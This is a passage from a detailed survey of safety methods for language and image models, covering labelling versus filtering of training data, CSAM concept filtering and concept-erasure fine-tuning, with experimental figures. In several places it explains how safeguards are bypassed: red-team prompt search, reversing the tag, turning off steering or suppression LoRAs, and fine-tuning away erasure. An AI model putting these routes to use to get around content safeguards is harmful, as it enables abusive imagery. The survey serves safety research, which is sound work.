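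Labelling cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second on safety in all three tasks. But in the personal information and Python formatting tasks, it reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how much the model's output differed from that of the much larger GPT-3. Filtering did better than labelling, though, on a test of writing working code.

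Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour. Under every training method, the models' behaviour got steadily worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. Labelling helped much more when it was used throughout training. On personal information, a model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of attack to become as bad as a model trained with labels only during fine-tuning was after one.

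Those tests always began with the marker for good text. Anyone with the weights could begin with the other marker, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate misuse of an open model.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) later combined the two approaches in *Safety Pretraining*. They filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it as educational material, added examples of refusals and inserted a tag next to unsafe passages. During generation, their program favours continuations that are unlikely to lead to the tag. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with all these measures combined, so the tag may account for only part of the drop.

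The best evidence that learning a bad concept helps a model avoid it comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean text, plus increasing amounts from the abusive forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. Without further intervention, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their activations during generation, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. Beyond a certain amount of 4chan text, this advantage shrank.

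Their explanation is that a network has more concepts to store than it has separate directions to store them in, so rare concepts end up overlapping with others. They define a concept's entanglement as

entanglement = the largest |v · w| over all other concepts

where v is the concept's direction, w is another concept's direction and both have length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with, say, medicine, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction. In a toy model, entanglement fell as Li and colleagues added examples of the rare concept.

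Nudity in an image model might behave the same way. If so, steering a model away from nudity might also steer it away from beaches and hospital beds if it had seen few nudes in training. This would also support Onoma AI's procedure for the GUIDED variant of Illustrious, which first taught provocative concepts separately and then suppressed them. But anyone running the model on their own computer can turn steering off.

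In language models, removal has the stronger record of preventing misuse. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of those flagged. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, while earlier safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

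Even so, the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Image-editing models have a similar weakness, since a user can supply a photograph of a person the model has never seen. Teaching a model what something looks like is also probably easier than teaching it virology, so the 10,000-step result may not hold for image models.

### One image model, seven datasets

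Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful experiment on images, reported in *No Safe Dose*. They repeatedly trained the same 1.2-billion-weight flow-matching model, changing only the training images. Their full dataset contained 7.94 million pictures made by other image models. LlavaGuard, a classifier that sorts images into nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. "Unsafe" is broad here, including nudity or sex (about 42% of the flagged images) and weapons or drugs (37.5%).

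The researchers made cleaner datasets by deleting the unsafe images and dirtier ones by adding extra copies of them. They also made smaller datasets, one of a million images and one of 100,000. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from innocent prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to produce unsafe content. The table shows how LlavaGuard classified them. The last column shows the result after further training on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures.

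| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, innocent prompts | All prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 25.3% |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 26.6% |
| 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| 9 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 30.2% |
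| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 33.1% |

Unsafe training images clearly lead to unsafe output, though the effect soon levels off. Friedrich and colleagues summarise it with a curve:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ)

where *p* is the unsafe percentage of the training data and *n* is 1.16. At p = 1.2 the fraction equals one half, so the ordinary dataset already produces half of the possible increase. A developer who cuts the unsafe share from 10% to 1% therefore gets only about half of the benefit, and the rest comes from removing the last 1%. According to the curve, a filter that caught 95% of the unsafe images in the ordinary dataset would leave an increase of only about 0.3 points. That is an extrapolation, since they trained nothing between 0% and 0.6%.

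They say the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images amplified its input 17-fold, because 20.6% of its output was unsafe. I don't find that ratio helpful, since nine-tenths of the prompts were requests for unsafe images, and a model trained on no unsafe images still produced 16.6% unsafe output.

The other three judges were LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma 2 and the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion. Their unsafe rates varied widely, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the clean model. But all three gave the clean model the lowest rate, and all three gave the model trained on 5% unsafe images a higher rate than the model trained on 1.2%.

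Training is partly random, so the researchers also trained five models on the clean dataset and five on the ordinary one, and ran each with five sets of starting noise. The worst result for a clean model, 20.1%, was better than the best result for an ordinary one, 20.6%. In both published grids of results, the first row is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying mistake, but the two groups still don't overlap when those entries are left out. The clean models varied more, with averages from 14.5% to 19.3%.

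### Does the number of unsafe images matter, or their share?

With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of output was unsafe when the dataset held 8 million images and 26.2% when it held 1 million. This suggests that the proportion of unsafe images matters more than their number. However, the model trained on the smaller dataset also had far more exposure to unsafe images. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million viewings, so each image came up about three times in the large dataset and about 26 times in the small one.

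Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training another model for twice as long on a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled the model's exposure to unsafe images, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The result supports their explanation, though it comes from a single model. It means that deleting a given fraction of unsafe images should help about as much in a dataset of 8 million images as in one of 1 million, but whether this holds for billions is unknown.

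Some kinds of content depend on training images much more than others. When the unsafe share of the training images rose from 0% to 1.2%, nude images rose from 2.7% to 4.5% of all output, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. This makes sense, because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a hateful picture can consist of ordinary objects in an insulting arrangement. Weapons were the most common kind of unsafe training image, but their share of the output rose by less than one percentage point. It is therefore better to filter the categories that most affect the output than the most common ones.

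### What innocent users see

The share of unsafe training images had no visible effect on the images generated from innocent prompts. Between 5 and 15 in 1,000 were classified as unsafe, with no consistent trend as the share changed, and Friedrich and colleagues regard this as classifier error. With only 1,000 prompts, they could have missed a difference of half a percentage point, which would matter to a children's app that makes a million pictures a day.

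This result supports removal less than it appears to. Most of the training images had detailed captions, which presumably described any unsafe content. Such captions work somewhat like labels because they let the network connect violent pictures with violent words. If that is why innocent prompts produced safe images, good captions protected ordinary users as much as deleting the images did. Friedrich and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A model trained on vague captions might have behaved more like an anime model that had lost its rating tags.

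Removal made its difference when people asked for unsafe images. On those prompts the clean model failed 18.3% of the time and the ordinary one 22.8%. That is a real improvement, but a small one for anyone willing to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With ten prompts picked at random from the test set, this gives about 87% for the clean model and 92% for the ordinary one.

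### Why the clean model still drew unsafe images

The model trained without unsafe images still produced them for a sixth of its prompts, which shouldn't happen if a model can only draw what it has seen. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues deleted every image that any of the four judges flagged, which removed another 14.7% of the data. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. The other three judges had mostly disagreed with one another about those extra images, and only 1% of the images LlavaGuard had rated safe were flagged by a majority of them.

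Unsafe output rose to 23.1% when the team trained on 1.5 million real web images filtered by LlavaGuard, which suggests that the earlier result was not due to the pictures being artificial.

A model that has learned bodies, kitchen knives and red liquid from harmless pictures can still combine them into an unsafe image, but it doesn't do so reliably. The team ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each on the clean model, and 57% of them never gave an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did.

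The text encoder also matters. SafeCLIP is a version of the CLIP encoder that its developers retrained to remove unsafe meanings from the numbers it produces. Friedrich and colleagues trained the image model with three different encoders, and these were the shares of unsafe output:

| Text encoder | Filtered images | Unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
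| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP with unfiltered images did better than the default encoder with filtered ones. Its image quality was about the same as ordinary CLIP's, though both scored lower than T5-Gemma on one measure of human preference. Removing a single "unsafe" direction from T5-Gemma's output didn't help, so SafeCLIP's effect must be more complicated than that. A developer has to choose the encoder before training starts, because the image network learns to use one encoder's output.

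### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

The last column of the first table shows that fine-tuning can weaken the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which the four judges considered safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. Among the models with the largest datasets, it rose most for the clean model, by 8.7 points, and that model's lead over the one trained on 1.2% unsafe images shrank from 4 points to 1.3. SafeCLIP lost about as much but still produced less unsafe output than T5-Gemma, at 18.6% against 24.5%.

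The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made these models more capable and realistic, so they carried out unsafe requests more convincingly even though no one had taught them anything unsafe. This might also help explain why newer models did worse in the paper's comparison of 17 released models.

Friedrich works at both Black Forest Labs and the Technical University of Darmstadt, and the company provided some of the computing power. Black Forest Labs filters its own training data, so it benefits from the finding that filtering works and has no drawbacks. The paper also warns that a model can meet a policy aimed at illegal content and still look unsafe under broader definitions, which suits a company that tested FLUX.2 mainly for NCII and CSAM. However, the finding that most of the risk remains after filtering does little to promote the company's approach, and the team has released its models,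 images and labels to other researchers.

### Filtering against CSAM

Friedrich and colleagues did not study illegal content, and could not lawfully have trained or tested on it. The closest evidence comes from Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Deleting known child sexual abuse material isn't enough, because a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful image. A developer also has to remove pictures of children, adult sexual material, or both. Child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and several large companies have promised to follow this and their other recommendations.

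Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in images. Even the best missed some, which would leave millions of images of children in a dataset of billions. They then trained models with and without the filter and measured how hard it was to produce a lawful, harmless combination of concepts that stood in for the illegal one. Human raters judged the results.

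The filter made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce, and a determined user needed just a few more attempts. Fine-tuning removed most of that difference. The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open models.

Fine-tuning could also undo a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues imitated such a filter by testing an old version of Stable Diffusion on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's release. No prompt they tried produced the character, but the model could draw it after fine-tuning. They suggest that an open model would count as secure only if changing it took about as much effort as training one from scratch. Current fine-tuning methods take far less.

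Removing a broad enough category of images from the training data does stop people from generating such images with prompts. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model that Nichol and colleagues trained without any pictures of people. Its developers found no prompt that made it draw a person, but very few customers would want a model with that limitation.

### Why the studies disagree about cost

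Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. The filtered model had an FID of 28.1 on everyday captions, against 27.9 for the ordinary model, and the two also scored nearly the same on prompt matching and human preference. Creţu and colleagues, however, found that filtering harmed the model's output. In one of their two datasets, it made playgrounds harder to generate and led to more paintings and similar stylised pictures of women and mothers. In both datasets, it made mothers look older.

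Part of the difference comes from what they removed. The unsafe images in *No Safe Dose* made up 1.2% of the data and included many that few people would miss. Children appear in many ordinary photographs, so removing those images also removes the parents, toys and playgrounds in them.

The two studies also looked for damage in different ways. FID and similar scores average over thousands of varied prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions a playground, a model could fail at every playground and its average would barely change. Creţu and colleagues also used an overall quality score, which mostly showed no significant change either. They found the losses by testing concepts that often appear alongside children. Friedrich and colleagues ran no equivalent test of subjects such as classical sculpture, breastfeeding or surgery, so their result shows that filtering does no large general damage,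 but not how it affects related subjects.

Creţu and colleagues also tried a filter that deleted fewer images by mistake. This fixed the problem with mothers and women in one dataset but made playgrounds harder to generate in the other. Better detection alone may therefore not stop filtering from making some ordinary subjects harder to generate.

Stable Diffusion 2 had already shown that a strict filter can make a model less popular. Stability AI released it in November 2022 after removing training images that a classifier rated as likely to be sexual. Many users complained that it drew people badly. The company acknowledged that the filter had also cut the number of ordinary pictures of people, and loosened it for version 2.1 two weeks later. Creţu and colleagues report that other researchers later found 2.1 could still produce sexually explicit images. Many people kept using version 1.5,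 whose weights they already had.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published an experiment that compares the same image model trained twice on the same set of pictures, once with the unsafe ones labelled and once with them removed. Friedrich and colleagues tested only removal. Park and colleagues used labels but had no model trained on filtered data to compare with.

The experiment would be a modest addition to *No Safe Dose*. Its unsafe images already have labels, so a researcher could add a rating tag to their captions and train one more model. The team's 21 main training runs took about 2,600 GPU-hours, or roughly 120 each. The researcher would need to test the new model with the tag in the negative prompt, with no tag, and with the tag in the prompt itself, since a person seeking unsafe images would put it there.

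Until someone compares the two methods directly, the choice depends on which users the developer is worried about. Labels are probably at least as good as removal for users who want clean pictures, and they work better with negative prompts. But labels also make unsafe pictures easier to request, while removal makes users who want them somewhat less likely to succeed until they fine-tune the model.

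The risk of CSAM makes it hard to choose labelling for a general-purpose model. A model trained on both adult sexual images and images of children can combine the two. If the developer keeps the sexual images, even with labels, the only way to prevent this is to remove the images of children, which damages the model's pictures of family life. Removing the sexual images appears to do less damage. It won't stop somebody who is prepared to fine-tune the model, but it is the better choice for a general-purpose model with open weights. Developers of models meant for adult illustration can't remove those images without giving up much of what their users want.

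## How does fine-tuning suppress a concept, and at what cost?

If a developer filters the training data and later finds that the filter missed something, they have to train the model again. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, that meant about 150,000 GPU-hours. Concept suppression instead fine-tunes a finished model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced ESD, a method that much later work builds on. ESD needs only the concept's name and 1,000 short training steps, with no new images.

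### A target made from the model's own predictions

ESD starts from a goal stated in probabilities. The more clearly an image shows the concept, the less likely the model should be to produce it:

new probability ∝ old probability / P(concept | image)^η

Here P(concept | image) is the probability that the image shows the concept, and η (eta) sets the strength of the suppression. Suppose the original model is equally likely to make two pictures, one with a 0.8 probability of showing nudity and the other with 0.1. The second picture becomes eight times as likely as the first with η = 1, and 512 times as likely with η = 3.

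Nobody can work out these probabilities for every possible image, but the noise predictions contain the same information. The difference between the predictions with and without a prompt gives the direction that makes a noisy picture fit the prompt better. Gandikota and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the goal into a target for each prediction:

target = empty − η × (concept − empty)

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Take again a single value in the picture and pretend that higher numbers mean more nudity. If the original model predicts 0.6 for an empty prompt and 0.9 for the prompt "nudity", then with η = 1 the target is

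0.6 − 1 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.3

The training program keeps one copy of the model frozen and changes another. In each step

1. the trainable copy partly removes the noise from an image, using the concept as its prompt;
2. the frozen copy makes two predictions for this half-finished image, one with the concept and one with an empty prompt;
3. the program combines the two predictions into the target;
4. it adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction for the concept moves closer to the target.

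Sampling then amplifies the change. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would raise the value for "nudity" to 0.6 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.85. If the empty prediction stays the same, the new model lowers the value to 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −1.65, so typing the word now works like a negative prompt.

Image models often generate nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the choice of which weights to fine-tune matters. The image network takes in the prompt through its cross-attention layers, so changing only these mainly affects prompts that name the concept. This suits removing an artist's style. The other layers shape the image whatever the prompt is, and Gandikota and colleagues trained those to remove nudity. When they trained the same layers to remove Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles also lost some of their features.

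### What the first experiments removed

The main test used 4,703 public prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and ESD at its weakest setting reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was retrained on filtered data, produced 417. Brief fine-tuning therefore worked better than retraining, at least on prompts not designed to defeat it.

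In a test of artistic styles, 13 people rated how confident they were, on a scale of 1 to 5, that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, not far below the artists' own work at 3.85. A negative prompt lowered the imitations' score to 2.22, and ESD lowered it to 1.12.

Stronger suppression does more damage to the model's pictures of other things. Gandikota and colleagues made three versions of the model with nudity suppressed, then used an image classifier to identify ordinary objects in the pictures each version generated. The last column continues the worked example.

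| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in object accuracy | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | −0.3 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | −2.4 |

The strongest setting removes less than a tenth more of the nudity than the weakest, but does almost five times as much damage. This may be because a target of −2.4 is far from anything the original model would have predicted.

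The researchers also removed ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the removed object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Removing French horns lowered their accuracy from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Accuracy on churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2% after their removal, and the model sometimes still drew a church but left out the crosses.

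Later methods try to limit this damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that aligns the unwanted concept with a broader category, so a request for a particular painter might produce an ordinary painting. Others change the text encoder and leave the image network unchanged. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* addresses damage within a single picture, where removing a concept from one area often spoils the rest.

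*Obliviate* (2026) shows that ESD's target also works in autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of using diffusion. The best strength varied between models, so a developer can't copy a setting from one to another. On Liquid, strengths of 2 to 3 removed much of the concept with little change in FID, the standard measure of image quality. On EMU3-Gen, higher strengths removed more of the concept but made image quality much worse.

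Further fine-tuning can bring a suppressed concept back, so Gandikota and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that users couldn't get around ESD even with access to the weights.

### Suppression as a LoRA

ESD changes the model's own weights, while LECO ("low-rank adaptation for erasing concepts") stores the change in a separate LoRA file. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates LECO to June 2023, three months after the ESD paper, and lists that paper as the project's homepage. Like ESD, LECO needs no training images. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, it learns entirely from differences between the model's noise predictions for different prompts, and can strengthen a concept as well as erase one.

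The group behind ESD soon developed a more flexible version. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA to increase one attribute and reduce its opposite:

target = prompted + η × (wanted − unwanted)

Suppose a slider is trained on the prompt "a person at the beach", with "clothed" as the wanted attribute and "nude" as the unwanted one. If the model's predictions are 0.6 for the prompt alone, 0.4 with "clothed" and 0.9 with "nude", then with η = 1 the target is 0.6 + (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.1. Unlike ESD, which only moves the model away from a concept, a slider also specifies what should replace it.

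A single pair of words can carry unintended associations, so changing one feature of a person can also change their apparent race. To prevent this, the developer lists attributes to preserve and adds each one to both the "wanted" and "unwanted" terms. If both terms include the same race, subtracting one from the other largely cancels out the effect of race.

The user can also adjust a slider's strength for each picture by changing α, the number by which the program multiplies the LoRA before adding it to the weights. Gandikota and colleagues report that raising α strengthens the edit just as a higher η would, but without retraining. In tests on Stable Diffusion XL, a slider that made objects rusty had about as much effect as an established editing method, but changed the picture much less overall (0.09 against 0.25 on a scale of visual difference). They also found that fine-tuning without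 the low-rank limit was less precise and gave worse images.

An adjustable suppression strength, α, is useful to an artist but makes a poor safeguard, because anyone who doesn't want the suppression can set α to zero or never attach the LoRA file. A developer can avoid this by merging the LoRA into the model's weights before release, which takes only simple arithmetic and doesn't slow the model down.

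### How Onoma AI made the GUIDED variant of Illustrious

Onoma AI used this kind of suppression on its anime model Illustrious. It first fine-tuned the model under strict labelling so that the model would learn provocative concepts separately from others. It then suppressed those concepts with a method based on LECO, for which Park and colleagues cite the *Concept Sliders* paper, and released the result as the GUIDED variant.

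The first step might help because ESD's formula sets a target that steers away from everything that distinguishes the concept from an empty prompt, including things that merely tend to accompany it. Suppose explicit drawings are often set in bedrooms, and one value measures how much a picture looks like a bedroom. If the model predicts 0.5 for the empty prompt and 0.7 for the explicit one, the target at η = 1 is 0.3, and the model learns to avoid bedrooms along with nudity. If careful labelling has taught the model to separate bedrooms from nudity, both predictions might be 0.5. The target is then also 0.5, so fine-tuning doesn't push the model away from bedrooms.

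It is unknown whether this happened in Illustrious. In its model card, Onoma AI describes GUIDED as "minimally safety controlled" and says it can "significantly reduce the likelihood" of harmful or unintended content, but gives no figures. Park and colleagues discuss the method under the heading "Safety control and Red-Teaming", but they don't report any red-teaming results, the strength of the suppression or the concepts they chose. Running the same few thousand prompts through both variants would show how much GUIDED reduces such content and how much it degrades other images.

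Alongside GUIDED, the company published the unsuppressed model, which it recommends as a possible base for future variants. Variants built on that base start with no suppression.

### Training on rewards

ESD needs a word for the concept the developer wants to remove. A developer who has a classifier can instead train the model on the classifier's scores for its images. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes a method that generates an image, scores it, and works backwards through the sampling steps to find which changes to the weights would have raised the score.

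One small experiment fine-tuned a model using a classifier for sexual content as the reward. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards it produced swimsuits laid out flat, with nobody in them. A picture of someone at a pool is a reasonable response to "swimsuit", but nothing in the reward favored keeping such images. The experiment has no failure rate or test on other prompts, so it is only an illustration.

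The same paper describes two ways reward training can go wrong. Models often collapsed into repeating a single high-scoring image, and two attempts to restore variety didn't solve the problem. Turning down the strength of the LoRA worked better than stopping early or penalising changes to the model's predictions, though that test used rewards for attractiveness. The researchers also deliberately trained a model to draw one animal, such as a mouse, so that a classifier labelled it as another, such as a cat. A model trained with a nudity classifier could in principle learn to draw nudity that the classifier misses, so a developer should test it with a different classifier.

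Preference training uses pairs of images instead of a score and teaches the model to favour the safer image in each pair. Lei and colleagues used such pairs for their user profiles. The pairs are usually fixed in advance, but the model's mistakes change as it learns.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, score new images throughout training to avoid this problem. Rather than a purpose-built safety classifier, they use HPSv2, an existing model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers and scores how well they match.

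The program first encodes a few safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and a few describing explicit content. Subtracting the average unsafe encoding from the average safe one gives a safe direction. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The image model makes 16 pictures from one prompt.
2. The program checks whether the prompt's encoding points away from the safe direction. If it does, the program shifts the encoding towards safety.
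3. HPSv2 scores how well each picture matches the encoding, shifted or not.
4. The program makes pictures with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The image model itself still receives the original prompt, so it learns to answer an unsafe request with a safe picture. The last step uses a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares each picture only with others from the same prompt:

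advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four pictures score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, the average is 0.24 and the standard deviation is about 0.037. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best picture an advantage of 1.6 and the worst −1.1. The division prevents prompts with widely varying scores from dominating training.

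Kumar and colleagues trained SafeDiffusion-R1, a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.4, on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 ordinary prompts. They tested it on the same 4,703 prompts used to test ESD, but counted detected body parts instead of images. They counted 646 for the original model, 121 for ESD, 31 for SafeDiffusion-R1, and 15 for a variant steered only by unsafe phrases.

A second classifier checked for seven kinds of inappropriate content, including violence and hate. The rate was 48.9% for the original model, 18.1% for the main version and 33.4% for the variant. The paper's summary gives the 15 detections and the 18.1% together, but they come from different versions.

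The effect on ordinary pictures is also mixed. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. However, most of the ordinary training prompts resembled GenEval's, so the model had in effect been trained for the test. A version trained only on nudity prompts still improved slightly, to 44.1%. But the main version's FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images, which differ from the photographs that FID uses for comparison. They may be right that the pictures don't look worse, but the pictures have clearly changed.

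A safety score can be misleading by itself because a model can avoid nudity by drawing nothing recognisable. In another experiment, when the only reward was for not matching unsafe prompts, the average nudity score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5 and the pictures lost their structure. With the steering reward, the nudity score fell to 0.002 and FID rose only to 98.5.

### Damage that standard scores miss

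FID can miss a picture with two vases where the prompt asked for three. Another common measure, CLIPScore, rates how well a picture matches its prompt as a whole. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) checked the details using TIFA, a benchmark of 4,081 prompts with about six questions each, on things such as the colour or number of objects. A vision-language model answers the questions from the picture.

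DES suppresses nudity by fine-tuning only the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the share of correct TIFA answers from 76.3% to 71.6% overall, and from 84.1% to 71.1% for food. These losses are hard to see from FID, which improved from 17.2 to 16.2, or from CLIPScore, which fell only from 26.5 to 25.5.

The table compares several methods on the same model. "Attack success" is the share of unsafe prompts that still produced nudity, averaged across five test sets, most of them designed to get past safeguards. The average GenEval score covers only four of GenEval's tasks, so it isn't comparable with the SafeDiffusion-R1 figures.

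| Method | Attack success | TIFA | GenEval | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 76.3 | 60.8 | 17.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 73.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 60.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 56.2 | 17.5 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 36.2 | 24.9 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 | 46.7 | 21.7 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 56.7 | 16.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 54.2 | 20.7 |
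| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 59.8 | 15.9 |

Methods that stop more attacks don't always do more damage to the model. MACE lost far more detail than DES and stopped fewer attacks. AdvUnlearn stopped almost all attacks, but its TIFA score fell by 13 points.

SafeCLIP's poor result is surprising because Friedrich and colleagues found that it worked well. They trained an image network with SafeCLIP from the start, whereas Yousaf and colleagues tested it in a finished model that had learned to work with ordinary CLIP. That probably explains much of the difference, and it suggests that a safe encoder works better when the image model is trained with it than when it is swapped in afterwards.

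Yousaf and colleagues trace the lost detail to the text encoder. Safety training pulls the encodings of ordinary prompts closer together, which makes it harder for the image network to tell them apart. They measure this with

spread = average squared distance of the encodings from their mean

DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. It also changed which prompts were close to one another. If three of a prompt's five nearest neighbours stay the same after training, the overlap is 0.43, because the two lists share three of the seven different prompts they contain. DES's average overlap was 0.52. The categories that lost the most spread and overlap also lost the most accuracy, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.90. These correlations are strong evidence of a link, although both come from comparing categories within a single method.

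To preserve the detail that DES loses, SAGE adds two penalties to its training, one for contracting the encodings and one for changing the relationships between neighbouring prompts. This recovered most of the lost detail with almost no loss of safety, which supports the explanation that these changes caused the damage. However, preserving the relationships too faithfully was risky. In a smaller test, a simpler version of the second penalty raised average attack success from 1.1% to 4.3%, apparently because it restored some of the original associations with nudity.

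SAGE was less effective on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 12.2% of attacks still succeeded and TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7. AlignGuard, a preference-trained safeguard, lost about as much detail and let 36.5% of attacks through.

### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer models can write legible text on signs and T-shirts, including slurs. To measure this, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, built ToxicBench, a benchmark that combines 218 prompt templates, such as a panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words. They kept 100 of the words for testing so that a safeguard couldn't succeed by memorising a list. All the recent models they tried, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, wrote the words readily.

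Filters designed for visual content missed most of these pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety filter caught between 27% and 46%, depending on which model made them. Software that reads the text and passes it to a toxicity classifier caught 91% of FLUX's pictures but only 50% of Stable Diffusion XL's, because the software can misread a misspelled slur that a person would still recognize.

The team then tested suppression. The table scores, from 0 to 100, how well the letters in the picture matched the requested word. A good safeguard would lower the score for offensive words but not for harmless ones. AURA, which the team adapted from language models, dampens the neurons most active for toxic text.

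| Method | Model | Harmless words, before and after | Offensive words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 |
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 |
| SafeCLIP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 |
| ToxicBench team's method | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |

None of the methods was selective. They mostly made the model worse at spelling. ESD was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could hardly write to begin with, so its result means little. The team used that model because ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule that doesn't fit Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. This incompatibility is probably a limitation of the original software, because *Obliviate* has since applied the same target to models with no noise schedule.

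The team's own method fine-tunes the text encoder to treat each offensive word as a similar harmless one, so that "scumbag" becomes "stuff bag". It damaged harmless words more than offensive ones by the measure in the table. The researchers prefer another measure, which finds the part of the text closest to the requested word and counts how many letters differ. Errors on that measure rose from 1.70 to 2.45 letters for harmless words and from 1.00 to 3.05 for offensive ones. The method may be somewhat selective, but this is uncertain because two reasonable measures disagree about which words it damaged more.

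### Which concepts can suppression handle?

Suppression works best on things with a distinctive appearance, such as nudity, a painter's style or a French horn. The results for SafeDiffusion-R1 show how much the categories differ:

| Category | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 81% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 75% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 67% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 64% |
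| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 63% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 35% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 33% |

Sexual content fell the most, as expected, since the unsafe training prompts were all about nudity. Suppression worked least well on harassment and illegal activity, probably because they have no typical appearance. For example, a picture of one person handing another an envelope could show a bribe or a birthday card.

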